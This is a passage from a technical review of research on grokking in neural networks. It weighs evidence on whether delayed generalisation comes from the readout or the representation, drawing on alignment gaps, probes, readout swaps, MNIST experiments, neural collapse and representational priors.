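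Last-layer NTK alignment is the cosine similarity between K and YᵀY after centring, with each matrix treated as a list of numbers. Centring subtracts the average representation from each representation and the average label from each label. The alignment is high when inputs of the same class have similar representations and inputs of different classes don't. The alignment gap is the alignment on training inputs minus the alignment on test inputs.

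Chou and colleagues connect alignment to learning speed through an idealised case. Suppose we freeze the encoder and train only W, by gradient descent in continuous time, on the squared loss ℓ = |WΦ − Y|²/(2n). Then:

1. W changes at the rate −(WΦ − Y)Φᵀ/n.
2. The error R = WΦ − Y changes at the rate −RK/n, because Φ is fixed.
3. The loss falls at the rate tr(R K Rᵀ)/n², where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
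4. If W starts at zero, then R = −Y, and the loss initially falls at the rate tr(Y K Yᵀ)/n².

If the representations average to zero, tr(Y K Yᵀ) is also the numerator of the cosine similarity. The trace equals the sum over classes of n_c²|m_c|², where n_c is the number of inputs in class c and m_c is their mean representation. A new readout therefore learns quickly at first if the class means lie far from the overall mean.

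Real training violates most of these assumptions, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge. The encoder keeps changing, and five of the six networks minimise cross-entropy with AdamW instead of squared error with plain gradient descent. The representation in the MLP for modular addition is the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so it can't average to zero. The cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the overall size of K, so a readout could learn at different speeds at two checkpoints with the same alignment.

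The assumption that W = 0 is the biggest problem. The gap peaks when W has already fitted nearly all the training examples, so R is small and the next update depends on the remaining errors rather than on the labels as a whole. Between full training accuracy and onset, when the evidence matters most, alignment therefore describes the first step of training a hypothetical new readout, not how training is changing the actual one.

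### A gap that closes while the readout stands still

The readout W doesn't appear in K, so replacing W with random numbers at any checkpoint would not change the gap at that checkpoint.

Suppose the representation is a single number, and there are four training examples and four test examples, each set labelled (+, +, −, −). The readout stays at W = 1, so the network answers with the sign of the representation. The training representations are always (+1, +1, −1, −1). With labels yᵢ = ±1 and no centring, alignment is (Σyᵢφᵢ)²/(Σyᵢ² Σφᵢ²), which is 1 for the training examples. The encoder then improves on the test examples in two steps.

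| Test representations | Test alignment | Alignment gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1, +1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| (+1, +1, +1, −1) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The gap closes as test accuracy rises, as in the permutation MLP, but the readout never moves. Nor was it ever at fault, because no other linear readout would have done better on the test examples at any stage. (Centring changes the middle alignment to 1/3 and leaves the others as they are.)

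The gap can also be zero when the network misclassifies every test example. If the test representations are (−1, −1, +1, +1), the test examples of each class still resemble each other, so test alignment is 1. But they have the same representations as the training examples of the opposite class, so test accuracy is 0%.

This can happen because neither alignment compares training examples with test examples. A gradient step on the training data changes the test outputs only through similarities between the two sets. If W = 0 and the representations are centred, the step moves the test outputs towards their correct labels in proportion to the sum over classes of n_c n′_c (m_c · m′_c), where the primes refer to the test set. This sum is large when the training and test means of each class point the same way. The alignment gap depends on the lengths of those means relative to the overall spread,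 but not on their directions. Calculating the sum at the saved checkpoints would test more directly whether readout updates favour the training data.

There is still a good case for calling the readout's learning biased. At W = 0, the gradient pushes the row of W for class c towards m_c minus the overall mean, so the representation determines which way training pushes the readout. In the first row of the table, the training examples push W firmly upwards, while the test examples would not push it either way. The readout then learns something that helps only with the training data, even though the cause lies in the encoder. Chou and colleagues also place the cause there in their summary of the process.

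But if the cause lies in the encoder, the gap is a second measurement of the encoder and isn't independent evidence that W was holding the network back. The experimenters split the examples into training and test sets at random, so an encoder that had learned nothing specific to the training examples would treat the two sets alike, apart from chance. A large gap means that the encoder has overfitted by grouping the training examples of each class more tightly than the test examples. This fits poorly with the simple view that the readout memorises while the encoder slowly learns to generalise. Memorised components spread across several layers, as in the cleanup account, would explain it more naturally.

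The gap can shrink because test alignment rises as the encoder learns the task, or because training alignment falls as weight decay removes memorised structure. Chou and colleagues report that alignment rose steadily in some runs but not in others, so one has to look at the two curves separately to tell which happened. A similar measure on unseen inputs can rise early. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), networks given a prior that favoured the true class structure showed greater similarity within classes than between them thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped.

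### What else changes in the controls

Chou and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the counterpart networks that don't grok. The gap therefore accompanies grokking, but we would expect the same of almost any measure of overfitting, because test accuracy soon follows training accuracy in networks that don't grok.

The controls also differ from the grokking runs in several settings at once. In the table, β multiplies the readout's initial weights, and each arrow points from the grokking run to its control.

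| Task and network | β | Learning rate | Training data | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, MLP | 1 → 0.005 | 0.0005 → 0.01 | 50% → 60% | 1 |
| Addition, transformer | 2 → 0.3 | 0.0005 → 0.0033 | 60% | 1 |
| Permutations, MLP | 1 → 0.01 | 0.001 | 42% → 75% | 1 |
| Permutations, transformer | 1 → 0.1 | 0.001 → 0.01 | 40% → 75% | 1 → 0.01 |
| Sparse parity, MLP | 1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 1 | 1,200 → 5,000 examples | 0.01 |
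| Sparse parity, transformer | 1 | 0.001 → 0.0005 | 1,000 → 5,000 examples | 0.1 → 0.01 |

Only the addition transformer keeps the same amount of training data. More data alone can remove the delay, as Power and colleagues found in the original experiments. It also makes memorising harder. In the permutation MLP, the encoder has to fit 90 training examples per class instead of 50.

Set size also affects alignment directly. Even if the representation has no pattern, alignment is slightly above zero, at roughly √(C − 1)/√(n²/N + n) for C classes, n examples and N dimensions. For 120 classes and 256 dimensions, this gives 0.03 for the permutation MLP's 6,000 training examples and 0.02 for its 8,400 test examples. In the control, it gives 0.02 for the 10,800 training examples and 0.05 for the 3,600 test examples. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap (training minus test) of about +0.01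 in the grokking run and −0.03 in the control. This effect is small, and smaller if the representation uses fewer dimensions, but it shifts the gaps in the direction of the reported result.

The permutation MLP's readout and embeddings share their weights, so multiplying the initial readout by 0.01 presumably makes the input embeddings 100 times smaller too. If so, this control changes the encoder as much as the readout, although it otherwise looks like the cleanest of the five controls with extra data because its learning rate stays the same.

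The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether a large β makes training rich or lazy, and a small gap would mean different things in the two regimes. In a lazy control, the encoder barely changes and can hardly overfit, so the gap would be small simply because both alignments stayed near their initial values. In a rich control, the encoder would quickly organise both the training and test data, so both alignments would be high. The controls for modular addition generalise from 60% of the pairs. Mohamadi and colleagues' result on fixed kernels suggests that this would be hard for a lazy network, so the controls were probably the richer runs, as the usual theory of output scale predicts for a small β.

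Chou and colleagues varied β more systematically in the transformer for addition, although they still divided the learning rate by β. When β was above 1, changes in training and test accuracy became negatively correlated, while the correlation between changes in training and test alignment stayed close to 1. These correlations are compatible with a gap between training and test alignment but don't measure one.

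A network that memorises and never generalises would make a more useful control. Nanda and colleagues' transformer without weight decay is one candidate. If the gap also closed in that network, its decline in the grokking runs would have little to do with generalisation. If the gap stayed open, we could at least rule out that continued training alone closes it.

### Fitting a fresh readout before onset

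A newly trained linear probe tests the readout more directly, and test alignment can't replace it. In one of Chou and colleagues' illustrations, two classes each have a variance of 0.01 on one axis, where their means are −0.1 and +0.1, and a variance of 10 on the other. Alignment is only about 0.001, although the best linear classifier gets 84% of points right.

Chou and colleagues list the linear probe among their four main measures. But for the algorithmic tasks, they describe only the results of fitting it to a related task. Those results can't show whether W lagged behind the encoder on the original task. They discuss probes on the original task only for handwritten digits and for image classification with noisy labels.

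The missing test would take little compute, because the checkpoints already exist and each probe trains for only 200 steps, but the training settings would need adjusting. The probe starts from random weights, and its weight decay of 1.0 is multiplied by a learning rate of 0.001, so decay shrinks the weights by only 0.1% per step. After 200 steps, decay alone would leave the starting weights at 82% of their original size. This protects against memorisation much less than a weight decay of 1.0 suggests, and a poor result might only mean that the probe had not finished learning.

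Others have fitted such probes on modular addition, with conflicting results. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) trained one-block transformers with p = 113. They optimised the embeddings and the readout with AdamW, and the layers in between with Muon, whose step size depends little on the size of the gradient. In each of five runs, they fitted new linear classifiers to the frozen representation, using only training pairs.

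| Checkpoint | Accuracy of the fresh readout on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.04–0.23% |
| After sustained memorisation | 0.02–1.12% |
| After grokking | 99.40–100% |

Guessing would score 0.88%. Once these networks had memorised their training data, a new readout was about as useless as the old one, so W doesn't explain the poor test accuracy at that point. This is what a late change of representation predicts. But each run has only one memorisation checkpoint, and Janati and colleagues don't establish when the usable information appeared between that checkpoint and the one after grokking. A fresh readout might have started working long before onset.

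The scores below chance probably reflect the structure of the task. For a given *a*, each answer goes with exactly one *b*, so the correct answer for an unseen pair never appears in a training pair with the same *a*. A classifier that relies on *a* alone therefore learns to give that answer a low score. This means a probe can do worse than guessing because of which pairs it was fitted to, even if the encoder's representation is not misleading.

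In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's one-hidden-layer network, a fresh probe was ahead of the network's own readout. The order reversed in their one-block transformer with p = 113, trained on 20% of the table. In every run, the fresh probe reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs later than the network itself, by a median of 1,200 updates. The probe also trailed in transformers with p = 89 and in transformers with two blocks, bringing the total to 30 runs.

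Kumar and Sankaranarayanan attribute the reversal to how the probe treats frequencies. It gives equal weight to all 56 frequencies of the answer, but the transformer's representation carried only 7 to 13 of them when the network reached 50%. When they restricted the same probe to the eight frequencies strongest on the training data, it led the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. So whether the encoder seems to be ahead of the readout depends on the probe.

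The restricted probe selects frequencies using only training data from the same checkpoint, so it avoids the hindsight in Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss. It still requires knowing that Fourier frequencies are the right features to look for, whereas the task-independent approach of Chou and colleagues does not need this knowledge.

But the network's own class scores, restricted to the same eight frequencies, led the full network by about as much as the restricted probe did. So the existing readout already handled the useful frequencies well, and memorised content elsewhere in the scores was obscuring its output. That content could come from the encoder, the readout or both. For the transformer, this result favours the cleanup explanation over the explanation that W points in the wrong direction and needs to be relearned.

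Their unusual optimiser may affect both the lead and the lag. In the transformer, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also added an output factor that slowly decays during training, which keeps the training loss from falling. Their two networks at least show that networks trained on modular addition don't always have a biased readout, even when they are trained in much the same way.

### Joining an early encoder to a late readout

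A second direct test would be to join the encoder from before onset to the readout from after grokking, without further training, and measure accuracy on unseen pairs. If the early W was the obstacle, this combination should do much better than the early network. Joining a late encoder to an early readout would show how much the early W can lower accuracy when the representation is good. Chou and colleagues don't report either combination.

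Combining an encoder and a readout from different points in training would be more informative if it worked than if it failed, because the two can change together without changing the network's outputs. For any invertible matrix A, the encoder Aφ with the readout WA⁻¹ gives the same outputs as φ with W, but the new parts may not work with the old ones. Janati and colleagues saw something like this when they continued training two branches from the same state after grokking. Each readout could decode its own branch's representation but not the other's, and the two readouts, identical at first, ended up almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.028).

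They avoided most of this problem by swapping the readout and representation from before and after a single update. Their transformers sometimes lost accuracy suddenly after grokking, and the study captured five of these collapses. With the new representation, the old readout still classified 91–100% of unseen pairs correctly, while the new readout classified 1–66%. The new readout also did badly on the old representation. Probes fitted to collapsed checkpoints from the same runs recovered 98–100%.

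A readout can evidently ruin test accuracy while the representation remains good. But these collapses also destroyed training accuracy, so they are not examples of a readout biased towards the training data, and they happened too late in training to explain the delay. In four later runs that normalised the representation and calculated the loss more accurately, updates to the embeddings caused the collapses instead.

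The alignment gap also misses the main cause of the five readout collapses. Almost all the damage came from the change in W multiplied by the mean representation, which adds the same vector of offsets to every input's class scores. In one run, this term alone reduced test accuracy from 100% to 0.93%. Alignment is calculated after subtracting the mean representation, so it can't show that the readout has become sensitive to that mean.

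In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) instead moved parts between networks at the start of training. A one-layer transformer first learned a + b mod 113. Jia copied some of its parts into a new network, rescaled them to the size of ordinary starting weights, and trained the new network on 2a + b. The table gives the average number of steps until validation accuracy reached 90% and stayed there, counting runs that never did as 30,000 steps.

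| Parts copied | Average steps | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27,950 | 2 of 12 |
| Middle block | 30,000 | 0 of 12 |
| Embeddings | 4,221 | 12 of 12 |
| Readout | 2,596 | 12 of 12 |
| Embeddings and middle block (the whole encoder) | 1,354 | 12 of 12 |
| Everything | 1,058 | 12 of 12 |

Starting with a trained readout shortened the delay at least tenfold, more than starting with trained embeddings did. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that the readout matters for the delay. However, copying the whole encoder and training the readout from scratch shortened it even more.

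The comparison is also uneven because both tasks have the same 113 possible answers. A readout that turns the cosine and sine of the answer into class scores works for both tasks unchanged, whereas the copied encoder computes a + b and has to learn to double a.

A good readout could also help by speeding up the encoder's training. The gradients that train the encoder pass through W, so a W that already responds to a few frequencies pushes the encoder to produce them. The gain from copying W therefore doesn't prove that a fresh network's representation was good enough early on and only lacked the right readout. In two-layer transformers, Jia found that copying the readout and the middle blocks but not the embeddings gave an average test accuracy over the first 5,000 steps that was 90 percentage points lower than copying everything.

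## Handwritten digits: a jump in representation or a faulty training recipe?

Image classifiers rarely grok under normal training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made one grok on the MNIST digits by changing the usual recipe in two ways. Evidence from image classifiers supports both sides of the dispute. One study found that representation quality jumps at the onset of grokking, while Chou and colleagues think the digit classifier groks only because the altered recipe harms its training.

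### Large initial weights and a thousand images

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained a small ReLU network on 1,000 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits instead of all 60,000, and multiplied its initial weights by a factor α greater than 1. The network soon classified its training images correctly, but its test accuracy improved much later. As in modular arithmetic, this delay grew steeply as they cut the training set towards a critical size. The same approach also produced delays in networks that classified film reviews and predicted a property of molecules, though these were less dramatic than on algorithmic tasks.

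They explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. For each size, they looked for the lowest training loss by rescaling the weights after every update. Plotted against weight size, the training loss is shaped like an L: high for small weights and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss is shaped like a U, with its minimum in a middle band. A network that starts above this band quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, and then has almost no gradient to follow. Only weight decay keeps moving it. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, shrinking the weights from size w₀ to the band at w_c takes about

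ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps.

With α = 9 and weight decay λ between roughly 0.1 and 1, the time to generalise varied as 1/λ. With much weaker weight decay, the networks generalised sooner than this formula predicts.

Liu and colleagues, who called their own way of inducing grokking "a bit artificial", also gave a reason to doubt that grokking on MNIST has much to do with learning a representation. They blended each digit image with an artificial one in which every pixel equals the label, and trained networks on blends ranging from pure image to pure label. With the full training set, neither the training loss nor the test loss depended much on the blend, so raw pixels are already nearly good enough. For addition, a similar blend of random and evenly spaced embeddings changed the test loss a great deal. By their estimate, a better representation can raise a digit classifier's accuracy from 95% to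 100%, but an addition network's from chance to 100%.

### An early change in the kernel and a late rise in capacity

*Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues, 2024) measured the neural tangent kernel and manifold capacity in image classifiers that grokked. The kernel had moved well away from its initial state before test accuracy began to rise. But manifold capacity rose rapidly at the same time as test accuracy, and related measures of class geometry improved with it. Manifold capacity did not rise sharply in networks that generalised without a delay.

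The kernel result counts against the idea that training stays lazy until onset. As Chou and colleagues describe it, the distance between two kernels was one minus their cosine similarity, so multiplying the whole kernel by a constant would not count as movement. But the encoder may not have changed early. The kernel's second term, h(x) · h(x′), depends on the readout W, because the derivatives with respect to the encoder's parameters pass through W. If W changes direction, the kernel moves even while φ stays fixed.

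Capacity depends only on the representation, and here the result favours a late change. The two findings are consistent if the network's early changes do little to separate the classes, and the classes become much easier to separate around onset.

Chou and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues for the kernel result but don't address the rise in capacity. They should have, because a sharp rise in capacity means a sharp fall in critical dimension, and they found that critical dimension falls gradually on algorithmic tasks.

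### The diagnosis of spurious grokking

Chou and colleagues reproduced the MNIST example with initial weights six times the normal size, 1,000 images and 200,000 epochs. Before onset, they found two warning signs:

- The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for a fresh linear probe, which they read as overfitting by the readout.
- Probe accuracy fell and critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse.

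Both signs disappeared under more ordinary training, so Chou and colleagues call this grokking spurious. Test accuracy did rise late, but they attribute the delay to a badly calibrated readout on top of a deteriorating representation, rather than to a representation that was slowly improving.

The second sign is a problem for both views, because neither predicts an early decline. The decline is easier to explain on MNIST than on modular addition. Random features of a digit image already contain much of the information a classifier needs, so memorising can damage them. In modular addition the inputs are two arbitrary symbols, and random features of them are almost useless for the task, so a probe's accuracy starts near chance and has little room to fall.

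The first sign is weaker evidence about the readout than it appears. Suppose the network scores 100% on training images and 40% on test images, while the probe scores 50% and 40%. The gap is 60 points for the network and 10 for the probe, but the probe is no better on test images. Chou and colleagues treat a probe that clearly beats the network as a separate sign, and they don't list it among their findings for MNIST.

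The control also changes three things at once. It reduces the initial weights to normal size, raises the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 and cuts training from 200,000 epochs to 1,000. Having ten times as many images could alone prevent much of the overfitting, so the comparison cannot show that large initial weights spoil the representation.

A second experiment in the same paper, on double descent, has a cleaner control. In double descent, test accuracy rises, falls and then recovers during training. Chou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% or 20% of the training labels wrong. Critical dimension rose as test accuracy fell. Neither change occurred when they removed the label noise and kept the rest of the recipe the same, so there is good reason to blame the recipe in this experiment.

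### Is 80% a sign of failure?

Chou and colleagues first suspected the MNIST recipe because its final test accuracy was only about 80%, whereas a support vector machine, a classical classifier, "can easily achieve near 98% on the same task". They give neither a source nor a training set size for the 98%. Such classifiers reach roughly that accuracy when trained on all 60,000 images, so much of the 18-point difference may come from training on 60 times as much data as the recipe uses.

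*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) is a fairer comparison because it used a similar recipe. Its network also trained on 1,000 images and started with even larger weights, but reached 88%. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published settings, taking an epoch as one pass through the training images.

| | Chou and colleagues, grokking run | Chou and colleagues, control | Sakamoto and Sato |
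|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, relative to normal | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Training images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hidden layers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight decay setting | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Updates | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 (when accuracy was 88%) |
| Share of initial weight size left by decay alone | 82% | 99% | 37% |

So the training recipe probably did lower the network's accuracy, though by much less than the comparison with 98% suggests. Chance doesn't explain the shortfall from 88% to 80%, because even with the 1,000 test images that Chou and colleagues used, a score of 80% is uncertain by little more than one percentage point.

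Weak weight decay may explain part of it. In Chou and colleagues' run, decay alone would have left the weights at nearly five times their normal size after a million updates, and would have taken about nine million to bring them back to normal. The late rise in test accuracy must therefore have come mainly from the gradient updates, not from weight decay as Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's formula assumes. Sakamoto and Sato's weight decay was 50 times as strong. Their extra hidden layer could also have mattered, but a run with 1,000 images, large initial weights and stronger weight decay would show whether the early damage to the representation depends on weak decay.

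### Shrinking classes and neural collapse

Sakamoto and Sato explain the delay by neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the representations of all training examples in a class converge on a single point. They argue that a network can fit its training data long before the representations converge, and that test accuracy improves when they do.

Their argument has three steps. The first bounds the test error. Let V be the variance of a class's representations over all possible inputs, after dividing by the length of the longest representation. Let m be the distance on the same scale from the class mean to the boundary with a rival class, counted as zero if the mean is on the wrong side. The share of the class that the network mistakes for this rival is then at most

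1/(1 + m²/V).

If m² is nine times V, for example, the share is at most 10%. Shrinking V lowers the bound whatever the readout.

The second step connects V to the spread of the training examples, which neural collapse reduces. The two converge as the number of examples per class grows, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful for the MNIST experiment. With 100 images per class, the constants in the proof allow the two quantities to differ by more than 100, although neither can exceed 1.

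The third step is that, with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the training loss becomes small after a number of training steps proportional to 1/η, and the spread becomes small after a number proportional to 1/(ηλ). Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the time the spread takes to become small and leaves the time for the loss unchanged. The spread's timing depends on λ because weight decay gradually brings the readout into balance with the layer before it. Once the two are balanced, outputs that match the labels closely require representations that are tightly clustered by class. In this account the improvement depends jointly on W and the encoder's last layer, so it isn't well described as one changing only after the other.

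The theorem gives a time by which the spread must be small, but doesn't prove that the spread stays large until then. It also assumes that the first hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, whereas the MNIST network has 200 units for 1,000 images.

The experiments are more persuasive. Before onset, the training images of 0 and 1 lay on the correct sides of the boundary. The unseen images were also centred on the correct sides, but were spread so widely that the network misclassified many of them. After 100,000 updates, the training images of each class had collapsed almost to a point and the unseen images were much less scattered. Across a range of weight decay settings, with five runs each, the spread of the training representations fell when test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted its training set. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen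 earlier. Sakamoto and Sato found the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

These plots of 0 and 1 can't show that the encoder was at fault before onset, because they measure distance along the direction that W uses. A different readout might have avoided the direction in which the unseen images were scattered. The later fall in spread is calculated without W, so it avoids this problem and supports Zheng and colleagues' finding that class geometry improves around onset.

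A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, didn't grok at any weight decay setting. Its test accuracy rose together with its training accuracy. Its representations were already well collapsed when it first fitted the training set, and it later reached 94% on test images. Sakamoto and Sato suggest that the filters supply useful features from the start, so no slow improvement is needed before the network generalises. This would also explain why Zheng and colleagues saw no sharp rise in capacity when there was no delay. But enlarging all the weights had made training unstable, so Sakamoto and Sato enlarged only those of the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers' weights started at normal size, which might itself have prevented the delay.

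Within-class spread is also an incomplete measure of quality, since it would be zero if the encoder mapped every image to the same point. In a small transformer trained on MNIST, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread tracked test accuracy, but within-class spread alone did not.

Sakamoto and Sato leave out modular arithmetic because they consider it closer to regression than to classification. This is a strange reason, since the networks in the standard experiments choose among p separate answers and receive no information about their order. The omission leaves their account untested on the tasks where Chou and colleagues found gradual improvement.

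### Scale, task or recipe

On MNIST, Chou and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Zheng and colleagues. If critical dimension rises before onset and then drops quickly, capacity dips and then jumps. This jump on images is harder to reconcile with the gradual fall in critical dimension on algorithmic tasks.

Some of the contrast could come from plotting capacity instead of critical dimension. Suppose critical dimension falls at a constant rate from 30 to 5.

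| Share of training completed | Critical dimension | Capacity (2 divided by critical dimension) | Share of total rise in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0.07 | 0% |
| 25% | 23.75 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 50% | 17.5 | 0.11 | 14% |
| 75% | 11.25 | 0.18 | 33% |
| 100% | 5 | 0.40 | 100% |

Two-thirds of the rise in capacity comes in the last quarter of training, although the critical dimension changes no faster than before. To compare the two studies properly, one would have to convert both sets of curves to the same measure.

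The time axis is a less likely explanation. On the logarithmic scale that Chou and colleagues use, the second half of a run of 200,000 epochs contains only about 11 of 200 checkpoints. This makes late changes look more abrupt, so the scale can't explain why their curves on algorithmic tasks look gradual. Plotting the image runs the same way could exaggerate a jump.

The task affects the starting point, since random features are already useful for digits, but sharp changes also occur outside image tasks. On modular addition, Kazanskii found that the average distance between neighbouring representations stayed stable for long periods and then shifted rapidly near onset, much like effective dimension. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports that the representation takes on a coherent overall shape, consistent with the circular structure of modular arithmetic, as the network groks,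 but not when grokking fails. Neither measure shows how easily a classifier could separate the classes, so both could change sharply while critical dimension falls smoothly.

The training recipe is the most plausible source of a real difference. Lyu and colleagues' theorem predicts a sharp transition when initial weights are very large and weight decay is very weak, which describes the MNIST recipe better than Chou and colleagues' algorithmic runs. But the theorem can't explain their own MNIST run, where the predicted transition would come only after about nine million updates. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on MNIST by reducing the output scale, which also suggests that the recipe is responsible, but their result doesn't show how fast the representation changed.

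Even so, an unusual recipe is not reason enough to dismiss the MNIST result. Sakamoto and Sato trained transformers on three text classification tasks, with normal or enlarged initial weights. None grokked, and the size of the initial weights made little difference. In every case, the spread within classes peaked as the network fitted its training data, then fell. This measure can therefore worsen temporarily without large initial weights. Representations also don't necessarily change uniformly in ordinary training. Chou, Le and colleagues found at least four stages of geometric change in networks whose accuracy had levelled off quickly, including one in which the classes became more aligned and another in which they became less aligned.

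Chou and colleagues' argument also risks being circular. They treat a worsening representation as a sign that grokking is spurious, and conclude from the remaining cases that the representation improves gradually in genuine grokking. If every case in which the representation first gets worse counts as spurious, no such case can contradict that conclusion. They need a test for a faulty training recipe that doesn't depend on how the representation changes, such as whether the network ends up less accurate than one trained normally on the same 1,000 images.

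## Experiments that change the representation or constrain the classifier

Two curves that move together during training don't show what causes the delay. One may drive the other, or something else, such as weight decay, may drive both. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the network and see whether the timing changes. Most have changed the representation. This is hard to do without also changing what the readout W learns, because W trains on the encoder's output.

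### Rewarding the network for grouping examples

In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, the researcher Gunner Howe trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition mod 97, with an extra term in the training loss. The term acts on the representation and bypasses W. A linear map shortens each training example's representation from 128 numbers to 64, and rescaling to length 1 gives a vector zᵢ. Each example i has a set of partners, and its share of the extra term is the average over partners q of

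−log [exp(zᵢ · z_q / 0.1) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / 0.1)],

where the sum runs over all other training examples a. The term is small when zᵢ is closer to its partners than to the rest. A factor λ sets its strength.

Howe varied only the choice of partners. In the true-structure condition, partners were the training pairs with the same answer, a + b. In a "sibling" condition, they had the same a − b instead, and in the shuffled condition, they came from random groups of the same sizes.

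The extra term also made the weights two to three times larger overall, which can change the timing by itself. For a norm-matched control, Howe recorded the weight norm throughout each true-structure run and imposed it, epoch by epoch, on an ordinary run with the same starting weights. The medians in the table count failed runs as 50,000 epochs, the training limit.

| Condition | Runs that generalised | Median epochs |
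|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
| True structure, λ = 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 |
| True structure, λ = 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 |
| True structure, λ = 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 |
| Sibling structure | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Shuffled groups | 0 of 20 | Over 50,000 |
| Norm-matched | 0 of 15 | Over 50,000 |

The shuffled groups prevented generalisation altogether, although the extra term had the same form as in the true-structure runs, so the content of the groups matters. But this shows only that a network can't generalise while a penalty holds its representation in the wrong shape, which both sides of the dispute would expect.

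The evidence that the right groups shorten the delay is much weaker. The fastest run used the true structure with λ = 1 and took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for the same starting weights without the extra term. But at that strength only six of the ten runs were faster than their counterparts, and chance would produce six or more 38% of the time. At the lower strengths, the typical run was slower than its counterpart.

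According to Howe, the sibling runs succeeded because representing a − b takes the same sines and cosines as a + b, whereas random groups can only be memorised. A companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), tested this explanation with groups of pairs whose numbers fall in the same bands of ten. Such groups are easy to learn but don't fit periodic features, and only 1 of 15 runs generalised.

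### Structure or weight size?

None of the norm-matched runs generalised, so the larger weights can't be what helped the successful true-structure runs, and probably held them back. Howe therefore fixed the weight norm at 45, close to where ordinary runs end up, and kept the true-structure term. All ten runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times.

The companion paper undermines this apparently strong evidence that a slowly forming representation causes the delay. In it, Howe also fixed the norm in ordinary training, with three runs at each value. At a norm of about 45, ordinary training was as fast as training with the extra term. The term helped at larger norms, where each additional 10 units slowed ordinary training at least 31-fold but training with the term by only 22%.

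At weight norms below about 40, ordinary training generalised within hundreds of epochs, while runs with the extra term stalled. A useful representation can therefore form quickly without that term. If the encoder is slow in standard runs, the size of the weights must be much of the reason, as expected under the lazy-to-rich account.

Howe found better evidence for early changes in the representation by applying the true-structure term only briefly. Using it for the first 2,000 epochs and then removing it gave a median speed-up of 2.7 times, and all ten runs generalised. Applying it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 gave a speed-up of 2.1 times. The typical run generalised thousands of epochs after the term was removed, so changes to the representation early in the delay can affect when the delay ends. This counts against the idea that nothing useful happens before onset, but it doesn't show that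 ordinary networks make the same early progress.

### Which moves first, the representation or accuracy?

Howe also measured the representation every 50 epochs. One probe compared how similar test examples were within and between classes. Another measured how much of the embeddings' variation lay in their eight strongest frequencies. In the true-structure condition, the similarity measure rose thousands of epochs before accuracy did. Across all 95 runs, none generalised before its probe measurements changed, and every run that completed the rise in frequency concentration generalised.

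A footnote qualifies the first of these claims. Only 51 of the 95 runs generalised, so the other 44 satisfy it trivially. For the 51, the claim requires only that at least one of the two probes cross a low threshold before test accuracy reaches 95%, so a probe that moved when accuracy was already halfway through its rise would still count as moving first. In the true-structure runs, the extra term directly rewards similarity within classes, so the early rise in similarity there is weak evidence about ordinary training.

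Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, tracked a related quantity without adding anything to the loss. ILDR, the inter/intra-class distance ratio, is

(average squared distance between class means) / (average squared distance of examples from their own class mean),

calculated from the representations of test examples. An alarm goes off when it reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication mod 97, the alarm came 950 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, on average, with a standard deviation of 250. The runs took about 5,100 steps to get there. In a single run on permutations, the alarm came at step 5,400 and generalisation at step 20,200.

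These leads are long partly because Golwala measured them to the end of the rise in accuracy. In five other runs, Golwala tested whether training could stop 200 steps after the alarm. Test accuracy at that point was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, so stopping would have been premature in four of the five. All five networks had passed 5% accuracy by then, so the alarm preceded onset by at most 200 steps. On this task, ILDR seems to detect the start of the jump rather than a long period of preparation. Slower improvement could still come earlier, because the alarm triggers only above a threshold.

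The alarm can also come late. When 40% of the table was used for training, it came 500 steps after the network had generalised. Golwala attributes this to the representation and accuracy changing together when data are plentiful. A simpler explanation is that this network reached 95% accuracy at step 3,000, the same step at which the alarm's baseline is set. Golwala reports no ordinary run that failed to grok, so we can't tell how often the alarm would be false.

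Golwala then changed the optimiser's settings when the alarm went off. On average over three runs, tripling weight decay brought generalisation forward from 5,567 steps to 5,000, and cutting it tenfold delayed generalisation to 16,267. But these experiments changed the optimiser, not the representation. Without runs that make the same change at other times, they also don't show that the change has a different effect at the alarm.

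### Squeezing the representation into fewer dimensions

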